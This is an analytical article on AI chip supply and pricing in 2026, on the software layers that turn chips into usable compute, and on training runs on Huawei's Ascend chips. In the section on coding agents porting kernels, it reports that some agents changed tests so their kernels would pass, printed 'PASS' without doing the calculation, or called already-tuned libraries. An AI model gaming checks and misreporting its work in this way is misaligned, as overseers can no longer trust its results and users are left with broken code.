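DeepSeek made its 75% price cut permanent in May. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose whether a better supply of Ascend chips was the reason. In August it released the finished model and raised prices, charging peak rates from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. DeepSeek (2026) presented the cheaper off-peak rates as a way for customers to schedule their work more flexibly.

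DeepSeek was probably still short of chips at its busiest hours, because charging double in the daytime makes most sense if chips are scarce then. Prices are only indirect evidence of capacity, though, and DeepSeek may have charged more partly because the finished model was better at agent tasks. The increase affected agents most, because the price of cached input rose twelvefold. The 50-step task described earlier became about 4.5 times as expensive, compared with 3.3 times for a single question.

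### Customers or research

A chip that is serving customers can't run an experiment at the same time, but the company can use customers' payments to buy more chips for later research.

Suppose a chip costs *c* dollars an hour and brings in *r* dollars an hour when it serves customers. If a lab pays for all its chips out of revenue, the share that serves customers must be at least *c* ÷ *r*. This leaves

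largest research share = 1 − *c* ÷ *r*

which is the lab's gross margin on serving. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, so revenue could support at most an even split. Heim cites reports that about 60% of compute went to research and development, which would require a margin of 60%. Labs also pay salaries and other costs, so in practice they need investors' money to keep research at that level.

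The formula assumes that a lab can spend its revenue on chips straight away. In a shortage, a lab that moves 10,000 GPUs from research to customers earns money now but may wait a year or more for the chips that the money buys. Its next model may also be late, which could lose it customers. If it keeps the GPUs in research, users who hit limits may leave for a competitor, and the lab then has less revenue to show investors.

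According to SemiAnalysis, Meta and SpaceX rent out spare computing capacity but keep the option to reclaim it for their researchers. Either side can end SpaceX's rental contracts with 90 days' notice, according to Michael Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). This flexibility helps SpaceX, but its customers risk losing the chips when they need them.

In April 2026, Albergotti reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading labs feared they had bought too little compute. He thought the shortage could help them by forcing them to focus on their best products.

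### Signs of easing in late 2026

By November rents were falling from their peaks. Parekh relays a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU per hour to between $10 and $12. An index of actual rental deals showed the B300, a Blackwell chip, down 24% since mid-October. The older H200 had fallen 16% since early November, to $6.53 an hour.

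Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Anthropic may be replacing old chips with newer ones that produce more tokens for the money, so the decision doesn't show that it needs less compute. Rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, had also slipped during November but was still 48% higher than in late August.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. She added that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, which had encouraged people to use more. Sam Altman, who thinks chipmakers overestimate future orders, agreed that supply was behind current demand, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

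According to news in early December, OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. The load on its chips could still have been rising, because token prices were falling and a company that halves its prices must serve twice as many tokens to keep its revenue level. But flat revenue leaves it less able to pay for new chips.

JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules against Chinese companies remotely using chips in Southeast Asia may also free some of those chips for other customers. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that capital and politics have replaced equipment and energy as the main limits on the boom. If so, some providers may still have to ration access in 2027 because they can't raise the money to pay for available chips.

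## How software turns chips into usable compute

A provider that can't buy more chips can still get more computing out of the ones it has. In April 2026 Nvidia reported that software changes alone had doubled the throughput of its existing machines on the industry benchmark MLPerf, according to The Decoder. Poor software reduces throughput, and it is a common weakness of chips that compete with Nvidia's.

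### One multiplication, layer by layer

In PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building neural networks, a researcher can multiply a grid of data by a grid of parameters with one line of Python, such as `C = A @ B`. The line doesn't specify a chip, so PyTorch checks which device holds the data and passes the operation to the code that supports that device.

For Huawei's chips, that code is a plug-in called torch_npu, which Huawei maintains outside the main PyTorch project. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that this makes the plug-in unstable, because PyTorch's developers change the framework constantly and their automatic tests don't check each change against outside plug-ins. A new version can therefore break on Ascend chips without anyone noticing until a user tries it.

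PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. This makes mistakes easy to find, but the chip may load the same data from memory several times. A compiler that processes several operations together can merge them so that the chip loads the data once. TorchTPU, Google's software for running PyTorch on its TPUs, has a mode that merges operations automatically. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) report in *TorchTPU* that this mode is 50% to more than 100% faster than running operations one at a time.

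The researcher can also have the whole program compiled in advance. On a TPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, PyTorch records the operations as a graph, TorchTPU translates the graph into a standard format called StableHLO, and Google's XLA compiler turns that into instructions for the chip. However, a prompt of a new length can force XLA to recompile the program, which delays the answer. Google's engineers were still working on this problem in April 2026.

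The multiplication runs in a kernel, a small program written for one kind of chip. A chip's fast internal memory holds only a tiny part of each grid, so the kernel cuts the grids into tiles, fetches each tile shortly before the chip needs it, multiplies, and writes the result back. If a tile arrives late, the arithmetic units sit idle. DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM*, a multiplication library for Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation), has a core kernel of about 300 lines, yet it matches or beats expert-tuned libraries.

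A slow kernel can noticeably delay a model's output. Huawei's CANN project publishes recipes for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Ascend, and one of them cuts the time for a single operation from 30 microseconds to 7.5. If a model ran that operation 100 times for each token, the faster kernel would save 2.25 milliseconds per token, or about a ninth of the 20 milliseconds available to a service that gives each user 50 tokens per second.

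Sometimes the routine doesn't exist. Before version 7.14, ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA, had no function for copying many blocks of data between CPU and GPU memory in one operation. The serving program vLLM, which moves key-value caches to cheaper memory when the GPU's memory is full, therefore had to copy the blocks one at a time. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* notes that no specification sheet would show this gap, though it determines whether the cheaper memory is useful in long agent sessions.

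Software bugs that produce wrong answers are harder to detect than those that only slow a chip down. One of AMD's kernels for mixture-of-experts models added its results into memory that hadn't been cleared, so leftover values got into the sums. The model still wrote fluent text, but it scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AMD fixed this in June 2026, but *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 still scored about 80% with 64 simultaneous requests, against about 94% at every other load tested. AMD attributed the drop to rare rounding cases and declined to prioritize a fix. Nvidia's chips also need software workarounds. DeepGEMM adds up partial results on the H100's general-purpose units because the chip's multiplication units are imprecise when they sum 8-bit products.

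If the grids are too large for one chip, a communication library splits the work and combines the partial sums. The exchange finishes only when every chip has taken part. If one process crashes or follows a different path through the program, thousands of others may wait for it without reporting an error. PyTorch/XLA, the predecessor of TorchTPU, required every chip to run identical code, but researchers commonly have the first process do extra work, such as writing logs. One user in a Hacker News thread complained of training runs on TPUs that silently hung after eight hours. That is a single anecdote, but if 6,144 GPUs, the number that pretrained Beam, hung for eight hours before anyone noticed, the developer would lose about 49,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $100,000 at $2 an hour.

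The driver, the lowest layer of the software, reserves memory on the chip and starts the kernel. The main processor usually sends the next kernel without waiting for the last one to finish. This is fast, but an error may surface many lines after the one that caused it. TorchTPU has a debugging mode that waits after every operation, which is very slow but helps engineers find mismatched grids, invalid numbers and memory crashes. Without a good tool like this, they may have to search for the fault by hand.

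### Delivered and theoretical speed

The simplest test of these layers is to time a large multiplication and compare the speed with the chip's peak. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests in which the H100 reached 700 to 750 trillion FLOP per second, about 70 to 75% of its peak. They estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 593 trillion, about 80% of its peak of 752 trillion. That would make Huawei's software look better than Nvidia's.

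That estimate is probably too high because it applies DeepSeek's finding, that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, to the H100's theoretical peak. DeepSeek must have compared the 910C with what an H100 actually delivers, which is 700 to 750 trillion operations per second. Sixty per cent of that is 420 to 450 trillion, or 56 to 60% of the 910C's peak.

Testing a single multiplication also overstates any chip's performance, because it leaves out communication, waiting and faults. Beam's pretraining run on Nvidia hardware had a model FLOP utilisation of 18%. The differences between vendors are therefore likely to be larger in complete systems, which use every layer at once.

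### Why developers write for Nvidia first

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when scientists did nearly all their computing on ordinary processors. Like every new platform, it needed software to attract customers and customers to attract software developers. McMahon recounts that Nvidia solved this by making CUDA work on the gaming cards that millions of people already had. It also made CUDA free, held a conference for developers, and sent engineers to help scientists move their programs to GPUs. In 2012 researchers used CUDA and Nvidia GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in deep learning. Nvidia later released cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines for neural networks.

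The lead now reinforces itself, because a software improvement adds more compute on a chip with a larger installed base. Making a common kernel 1% faster adds the equivalent of 10,000 chips if a million are in use, but only 200 if 20,000 are in use.

Bugs also surface sooner on widely used chips. A fault that occurs once in a million chip-hours will appear within about an hour across a million chips, but a company with 1,000 chips will wait about six weeks to see it. Once someone posts a fix, everyone else with that chip benefits. An intern who had spent six months on Huawei's Ascend 910B wrote in February 2025 that he could rarely find solutions online and had needed Huawei's engineers to solve some problems. One commenter expected CANN to take until 2027 to become mature and easy to use.

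PyTorch extends Nvidia's advantage to people who never write CUDA code. Its developers test and tune new features on Nvidia GPUs first, and its standard installation is set up for those GPUs. Even a model's dimensions can favour Nvidia. Basile and colleagues often see models that divide attention into units of 64 numbers, although TPUs multiply most efficiently at 128 or 256. A developer who moves such a model to a TPU has to accept lower efficiency or redesign and retrain the model.

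Chips have an advantage when engineers are writing software for them, and those chips aren't always Nvidia's. Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs served DeepSeek-R1 well for years. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, they run Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, poorly because nobody has written the special kernels it needs on them. Nvidia's older chips fall behind when engineers move on to newer ones, despite CUDA and a huge installed base.

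### Huawei's refusal and its partial imitation of CUDA

Many of Nvidia's rivals try to make their chips run CUDA programs, but Huawei's Eric Xu told reporters in September 2025, "We don't support the CUDA ecosystem" (Sun, 2025, *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*). He argued that Huawei could spend heavily on compatibility with old versions of CUDA, then find that it no longer worked or was no longer available. To avoid depending on any Western technology, he said, Huawei would build up its own CANN platform and MindSpore, its alternative to PyTorch. He admitted that Huawei's tools were behind Nvidia's and that engineers were reluctant to change their habits.

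In 2026 Huawei moved much closer to CUDA in how programmers tell a chip to do many things at once. Older Ascend chips use SIMD, in which the programmer loads a row of numbers into the chip's registers and applies one instruction to all of them. CUDA uses SIMT, in which the programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs thousands of threads together, each able to read memory and follow its own branch of the code. Huawei's *SIMD and SIMT Programming* recommends SIMD for regular work such as matrix multiplication, and SIMT for irregular work such as attention and sparse operations.

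The Ascend 950PR supports both. Zuhair, in *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, describes how the new software, CANN Next, also copies CUDA's way of grouping threads into blocks and smaller groups called warps. Developers write new kernels in a familiar style, and Huawei's own compiler turns them into Ascend instructions. CANN Next does not translate existing CUDA programs. Zuhair quotes Reuters' sources as saying that Chinese technology firms were much happier with the 950PR partly because it was more compatible with CUDA.

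This doesn't contradict what Xu said, because Huawei copied the programming style without relying on Nvidia's software. Huawei had already announced at the same September event that its next chips would support SIMT, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025).

A kernel written in a CUDA-like style still has to be tuned for the Ascend chip. The best thread count and block size differ between Nvidia and Ascend chips, so a ported kernel may run correctly long before it runs fast. The new Ascend architecture also creates work for Huawei's existing users, and CANN added a guide in 2026 for moving kernels to it from the older one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* suggests that the need to redesign software may be one reason Huawei's newest supernodes have spread slowly, though a shortage of chips would have the same effect.

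AMD has run into the same difficulty. Shan and colleagues call the instruction set of its new MI455X chip a clone of Hopper's, which makes the chip easier for CUDA programmers to use. But the MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, where earlier AMD chips used 64, and in July 2026 AMD still hadn't written many of the most valuable kernels for the new size.

### PyTorch, open source and TileLang

A chip company can also ignore CUDA and concentrate on PyTorch, since most researchers never write code at a lower level. Google aims for TorchTPU to let developers run existing PyTorch programs on its chips by changing only the device name. Huawei has the same goal for torch_npu, and both companies use an interface that PyTorch provides for new kinds of hardware. But these plug-ins can only call kernels that have been written for the chip, and programs with custom CUDA kernels still need rewriting.

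ONNX, a standard file format for finished models, lets a developer train a model on Nvidia chips and run it on others. It helps only with inference, and some PyTorch operations don't convert cleanly.

Publishing the software lets outsiders fix it. In September 2025, Huawei promised to open-source CANN's operators that month and its core components by December. In August 2026 it also released the base of its compiler and offered outside programmers internships and paid tasks, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. Outsiders also need chips to test their changes, and Huawei has pledged 30,000 development boards and 1,500 petaFLOP per second of computing power a year, which would equal about 2,000 Ascend 910Cs if measured at 16-bit precision.

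Open projects also let competitors share one another's work. Nvidia publishes NIXL, a library that moves key-value caches between machines, and AMD had been maintaining its own separate copy. In June 2026, maintainers including Nvidia staff accepted AMD's code into the main version after AMD showed that it didn't affect Nvidia's chips. AMD no longer has to update its own copy each time NIXL changes, but it depends on a project that its main competitor runs.

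The most ambitious approach is a language that isn't tied to any particular chip. *TileLang* (2025) describes one in which the programmer writes a kernel as steps on whole tiles: copy a tile of each grid into fast memory, multiply them, add the result to a running total, and copy the total out. The compiler works out how to spread the steps over threads and when to fetch each tile, and experts can override its choices.

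DeepSeek first recommended its TileLang kernels for quick experiments and debugging, according to AMD's guide to using the language on its chips. By September 2026, most of the operators DeepSeek used to train its V4 models were written in TileLang, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek开源面向华为昇腾平台基础设施组件* (2026). DeepSeek then released an Ascend version, developed with Huawei's help. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* quotes DeepSeek's view that a new software ecosystem first needs a universal, easy language.

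Engineers still have to add support for each chip to the compiler, and the quality of the compiled code depends on that work. Earlier versions of TileLang supported Ascend through adapters. The September release added code generation, automatic scheduling and synchronisation made for the Ascend 950, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepSeek also published separate Ascend libraries for matrix multiplication and communication, so it evidently didn't rely on TileLang for the most important routines. The multiplication library has the same interface as the Nvidia version, so a program written for one can call the other with few changes. A TileLang kernel that is easy to move to Ascend is just as easy to move back, so the language reduces dependence on CUDA without tying developers to Huawei.

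### What Google, Amazon and AMD had to do

Google has long trained and served its own models, including Gemini, on TPUs. It controls the chip, the compiler and the model, so its engineers can change whichever is easiest. Outside customers have waited longer for TPUs to become easy to use. In April 2026 Google was still working on a public code repository for TorchTPU, integration with popular serving programs such as vLLM, and proper support for inputs of varying length.

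Large buyers now want this flexibility for themselves. *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a joint presentation by Meta and Google, describes mixed fleets of chips as the new standard. In its summary of a TPU benchmark, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports up to 50% better performance per dollar. Google submitted no results for its latest chips to the April round of MLPerf, so buyers couldn't compare them there.

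Amazon took a similar route with Trainium. According to PyTorch, PyTorch programs can run on Trainium through PyTorch/XLA, the package that Google's older TPU support used. Amazon also had code in NIXL before AMD did. Anthropic's agreement to secure up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon shows that a developer with strong engineers will accept a less common chip if it can get large quantities. A small team without kernel specialists would find the switch much harder.

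AMD sells to many customers, so its record is a better guide to what an ordinary buyer faces. Microsoft bought AMD's MI300X in 2023, then skipped the next two models because of unreliable memory and poor software. It has now agreed to buy the MI455X. SemiAnalysis, which tests AMD and Nvidia chips daily, once saw no chance of AMD catching Nvidia. It now thinks AMD has a great chance if it fixes production problems and a shortage of test machines.

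The improvement came from steady work on kernels. According to Shan and colleagues, fixes to AMD's software in under 30 days made Kimi K2.5 respond up to 18 times as fast. Between February and May 2026, the peak output of AMD's MI355X on another Chinese model, Qwen3.5, rose from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second per GPU. Gains this large also show how badly the chips had performed before.

In August SemiAnalysis published a tougher benchmark, AgentX, which both vendors helped to develop. It replays about three months of the firm's own sessions with coding agents, in which a typical request has 140,000 tokens of input and 396 of output. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, say that long sessions of this kind now dominate inference. The results depend heavily on the software:

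| Model | Software on AMD's MI355X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang, an open-source serving program | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM, AMD's own program | AMD gives more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 racks over part of the range |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kernels not yet tuned for high throughput | AMD falls behind Nvidia's B200 at high throughput, despite 1.5 times the memory |

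The SGLang comparison comes from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, the ATOM comparison from a companion article with the same title, and the DeepSeek result from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The two GLM rows measure different things, so they don't show exactly how much difference the software makes. But the same chip can perform much worse than a competitor or beat it depending on which program runs it, and AMD's own program lacked several features that production services need, such as moving caches to cheaper memory.

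AMD's remaining weakness is combining optimisations. Its engineers can make a single one work, but several together sometimes break the system, and which combinations work depends on the model and the network. AMD also offers stock to win customers. OpenAI and Meta can earn shares worth about 105% of what they spend on the new chips, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and they buy enough. Weaker software can't be the only reason for the offer, because AMD also faces a rival that customers know better and a slow start to production.

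### Do coding agents make porting cheap?

Shan and colleagues argue that AI coding agents have greatly weakened Nvidia's advantage, because a small team can now do work that used to require many CUDA engineers. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD chips. SemiAnalysis has the equivalent of two and a half engineers using agents to run new models on AMD hardware at release, trace errors and send fixes to the open-source projects. AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, made the whole system about 21.8% faster on the MI355X by rewriting one type of multiplication.

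These are strong results for getting a model to run, which used to take months. But Anthropic has an interest in showing what Claude can do, and Brown doesn't say how fast the ported software was or how much tuning it needed afterwards. GEAK also fell short on the grouped multiplications that mixture-of-experts models rely on, where its gains stopped at about 10%.

Checking an agent's work has become a large part of the job. Some agents changed the tests so that their kernels would pass, printed "PASS" without doing the calculation, or called a library that human experts had already tuned. AMD's engineers had to block each of these tricks. One of their own tools had also been timing the original kernel instead of the agent's version. An agent that didn't cheat could still miss an error like the uncleared memory, which produced fluent text and showed up only in an accuracy test.

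AMD's agents optimize for SemiAnalysis's published benchmark results. SemiAnalysis welcomes this because the improvements go into widely used software, but kernels tuned for a few benchmark models may help other models less.

Agents also need chips, because they have to test their code on real hardware. An engineer working on a system that spans several machines used to need a couple of servers, but can now run dozens of agents. If 100 engineers each ran ten agents, and each agent needed two eight-GPU servers, they would need 16,000 GPUs, twice the 8,000 that AMD planned to add for its developers in the second half of 2026. In July AMD was short of capacity, so it took test machines away from the team working on vLLM, which set back the team's work on automatic testing.

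Agents have therefore made labour a smaller part of the cost of porting and test hardware a larger one. Better coding models should reduce the number of failed attempts, but the successful ones still have to be run on the target chip, at the scale where faults appear. AMD also has an advantage with agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are public, so an agent can read the code it needs to change. Huawei opened the base of its compiler only in August 2026. Nvidia's engineers can use the same agents, and they have more than ten times as many GPUs in stable development clusters as AMD's engineers do.

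## Training and running models on Huawei's chips, 2025 to 2026

In the first half of 2025, Huawei trained two large language models on its own Ascend chips. DeepSeek, one of China's strongest AI developers, reportedly tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips over roughly the same months.

### Huawei's runs and DeepSeek's failure

Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and the company tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek never completed a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices. The newspaper's sources described unstable runs, slow links between chips, and software that was worse than Nvidia's. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

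Slow links and weak software lower model FLOP utilisation (MFU), while instability lowers the share of time spent running. Developers can tolerate a low MFU if they have time, but a run that keeps crashing may never produce a model.

Huawei's own results from that spring look much better. The first model was dense, meaning it used all 135 billion of its parameters for every token. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reached an MFU of more than 52% on 8,192 chips. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35 to 50% healthy on Nvidia hardware.

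The second model was a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, the type DeepSeek builds. These models are harder to train efficiently because the chips must send tokens to one another's experts and back in every layer. Huawei's engineers raised MFU from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on about 6,000, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). They separated the traffic inside each server from the traffic between servers, overlapped both with calculation, moved some intermediate results to the servers' main memory, and shifted experts between chips when some chips became overloaded.

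Throughput rose 2.4-fold, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second. Adding chips accounts for a factor of 1.5 and higher model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for a factor of 1.6. On the original 4,000 chips, the software work alone would have raised throughput as much as adding about 2,350 chips.

Huawei also chose a model to suit the chip. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 designs and picked one with wide layers, because Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and link speeds. DeepSeek had developed its models and training code on Nvidia GPUs, so it had to get an existing design working on Ascend. That probably explains part of the difference between the two companies' results, along with Huawei's better knowledge of its own hardware.

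Huawei's published figures are less informative about stability, one of DeepSeek's main complaints. The company has claimed a 70% cut in daily training failures but gave no starting figure, as Ryan Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China. The remaining rate could therefore be one failure a week or several a day.

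### Which chips pretrained DeepSeek V4

When DeepSeek released its V4 preview in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had done some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Huawei didn't say whether this was pretraining or work closer to inference, such as generating synthetic data.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a routine that the company tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The routine merges the exchange of tokens between experts with the experts' calculations, so that the chips don't sit idle while data travels. It made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and work that needs quick responses up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek published the CUDA version.

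Several details suggest that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips:

- DeepSeek wanted pretraining, post-training and inference to give identical results down to the last bit, so it replaced Nvidia's standard multiplication library with its own DeepGEMM throughout. It released DeepGEMM for Ascend only on 30 September 2026, five months after the preview, according to Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*.
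- DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit number format called FP8. Ryan Cunningham notes that Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8 natively. The Ascend 950 does, but DeepSeek didn't expect Huawei to ship 950 supernodes at scale until the second half of 2026.
- In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that Ascend chips had so far mainly supported inference for DeepSeek's models.

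The simplest reading is that Nvidia chips did the pretraining and Ascend chips did some of the work that resembles inference. Ryan Cunningham also finds no evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei hardware. Still, none of this rules out a private Ascend version of DeepGEMM or a small pretraining run on older chips.

Neither company has published how long the adaptation took, but the dates show that it came in stages. Ascend machines could run V4 on the day of its preview, less than a year after the failed R2 runs became public. DeepSeek published the Ascend versions of its training and inference kernels in September and its Ascend inference code in December.

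V4's design may also make slow links less of a problem. Its larger version, V4-Pro, does about 6,144 floating-point operations for every byte its experts send. At that ratio, a chip with the 910C's peak of 752 trillion operations per second needs about 122 billion bytes per second for expert traffic, and a faster link would add little. This estimate leaves out other kinds of traffic, which mattered more when a team in Shenzhen trained V4-Pro on Ascend.

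### Post-training V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, adjusting all 1.6 trillion of its parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Even so, Feng wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper published in July, appears to describe the same work. James calls the team Huawei-led, but the paper's title page credits the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute.

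The Shenzhen team began with a publicly available recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascend and measured an MFU of 11.67%. During a training step, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Exchanging tokens between experts, the traffic that DeepSeek's rule covers, made up only 14.5% of that communication. This share was small because the team used Huawei's CloudMatrix384 supernode, which links 384 chips closely. Combining partial sums and synchronising the copies of the model took almost half of the communication time, and passing results from one stage of the model to the next took over a third.

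Limited memory was one cause. The software treats each half of a 910C as a separate accelerator with 64 gigabytes, so the team had to split the model into many pieces, which added traffic between them. The team reduced the number of pieces in the attention layers from four to two, did not split individual experts, and moved some of the training records to the servers' main memory.

The rest of the delay came from kernels. Large matrix multiplications kept the chip's multiplication units about 90% busy. But V4 also uses a new kind of attention that covers only part of a long text. The kernels for this attention took about a quarter of the calculation time, during which the arithmetic units were almost idle because data had not reached them. The chip also launched 206,503 kernels in a single step, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds, because PyTorch was running many simple operations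 one at a time.

Merging chains of small operations into single kernels made those parts of the model 1.9 to 8.9 times as fast. An AI agent that the team built to rewrite kernels made the new attention only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. All the changes together raised MFU to 34.22%, 2.93 times the starting figure.

A threefold gain within a few months of the model's release shows how much ordinary users of the public recipe were losing. It also shows that Ascend's software was weakest on the operations DeepSeek had just invented, which nobody had properly tuned, while Huawei had already tuned those that every model uses. Each new model design will reopen this gap unless its developer writes Ascend kernels before release, as DeepSeek publicly began doing in September.

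Each Nvidia GPU that Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam did about 1.6 times as much useful work per second as the 910C, although the two jobs were different. Beam's pretraining used 18% of each GPU's 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, or 405 trillion, while the 910C reached 34.22% of its 752 trillion, or about 257 trillion. The 910C's percentage is higher, but slower chips are easier to keep busy because they need less data per second.

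The evidence on stability is more limited. The team trained the smaller V4-Flash on 128 accelerators for 800 steps without a fault. Each step covered up to 128 passages of 8,192 tokens, so the run processed at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 40,000 times as many. The team also covered only further pretraining and fine-tuning on worked examples, leaving reinforcement learning for later.

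### LongCat 2.0

In mid-2026, Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and local services company, said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The company's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Meituan pretrained it on more than 35 trillion tokens and says no training failure forced it to go back to an earlier saved copy.

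Pretraining on this scale takes about

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is close to the total for V4-Pro and for the dense Pangu Ultra that Huawei trained a year earlier. Ascend-class chips had already been used for this much calculation, but this time a company other than the chip's maker said it had done it, on about six times as many chips.

Meituan hasn't named the chip, and its remark that its accelerators had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800 can't settle which one it was. Ryan Cunningham concludes from the remark that it was probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar, because a 910C has 128 gigabytes. But a 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes each, and the Shenzhen team counted each die as an accelerator. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, notes that other people infer the 910C from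 the same 64 gigabytes.

Nor has Meituan disclosed how long the run took. Ryan Cunningham estimates 33 days, or about 1.7 million accelerator-days. He assumes an MFU of 30%, taken from Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, and a share of time running between 40% and 75%. The 33 days correspond to the top of that range if each accelerator peaks at about 315 trillion FLOP per second, which is a reasonable figure for a 910B:

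1. The cluster's peak speed is 50,000 × 315 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
2. At an MFU of 30% and with progress 75% of the time, it does about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second.
3. Dividing 1.0 × 10²⁵ by that speed gives about 2.8 million seconds, or 33 days.

The answer depends heavily on the two efficiency figures. The table keeps the same chips and uses MFUs that teams have measured on Ascend.

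| MFU | Where a team measured it | Days, if running 75% of the time | Days, if running 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | V4-Pro with the public recipe | 85 | 159 |
| 18.9% | Pangu Ultra MoE before tuning | 52 | 98 |
| 30.0% | Pangu Ultra MoE after tuning | 33 | 62 |
| 34.2% | V4-Pro after tuning | 29 | 54 |

The 33-day figure also depends on the type of chip. It falls to 28 days if each of the 50,000 accelerators was one die of a 910C, with half of that chip's peak speed, and to about two weeks if each was a complete 910C.

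LongCat's training time can also be estimated from Pangu Ultra MoE's measured throughput, without relying on peak speed or MFU. Pangu Ultra MoE processed 1.46 million tokens per second on 6,000 chips, or about 243 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips would process 35 trillion tokens in 33 days without stopping, or 44 days if they made progress 75% of the time. LongCat is a larger model, but its kind of attention needs less computation, so its speed per chip could have been lower or higher. A month is a fair guess if everything went well, but two months would fit Meituan's statements equally well.

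An early version of the model card gave the pretraining compute as "millions of accelerator-hours". That is too low for the 910B, unless it means tens of millions. Ten million hours at peak speed, with no waiting or faults, would deliver only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 33-day estimate comes to about 40 million hours.

Meituan's claim about stability is the most important one for judging maturity, because faults become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 6,000 chips would lose one about every seven hours, and a cluster of 50,000 about every 53 minutes. Finishing a run at that rate requires software that finds the bad chip, replaces it and resumes within minutes. Meituan describes checks that catch random memory errors, and operations that give the same result every time, which makes faults easier to trace. If its account is accurate, Meituan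 had solved the kind of problem that reportedly stopped DeepSeek a year earlier. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the account, and Meituan hasn't published the run's failure rate or MFU.

Meituan's training run also took a lot of specialised work. Its engineers divided the training across the chips in six ways, one of which they invented for a part of the model that stores common word patterns. The company says that grouping the chips into supernodes of up to 48 machines raised pretraining throughput by about 30%. A team without such engineers could not expect the same result.

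Meituan said LongCat matched or beat leading American models on some coding benchmarks. In third-party tests, it scored near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, well behind the leaders. These results are weak evidence of the chips' quality, because chips affect how long a given calculation takes much more than how good the resulting model is.

### How many Ascends equal one Nvidia chip

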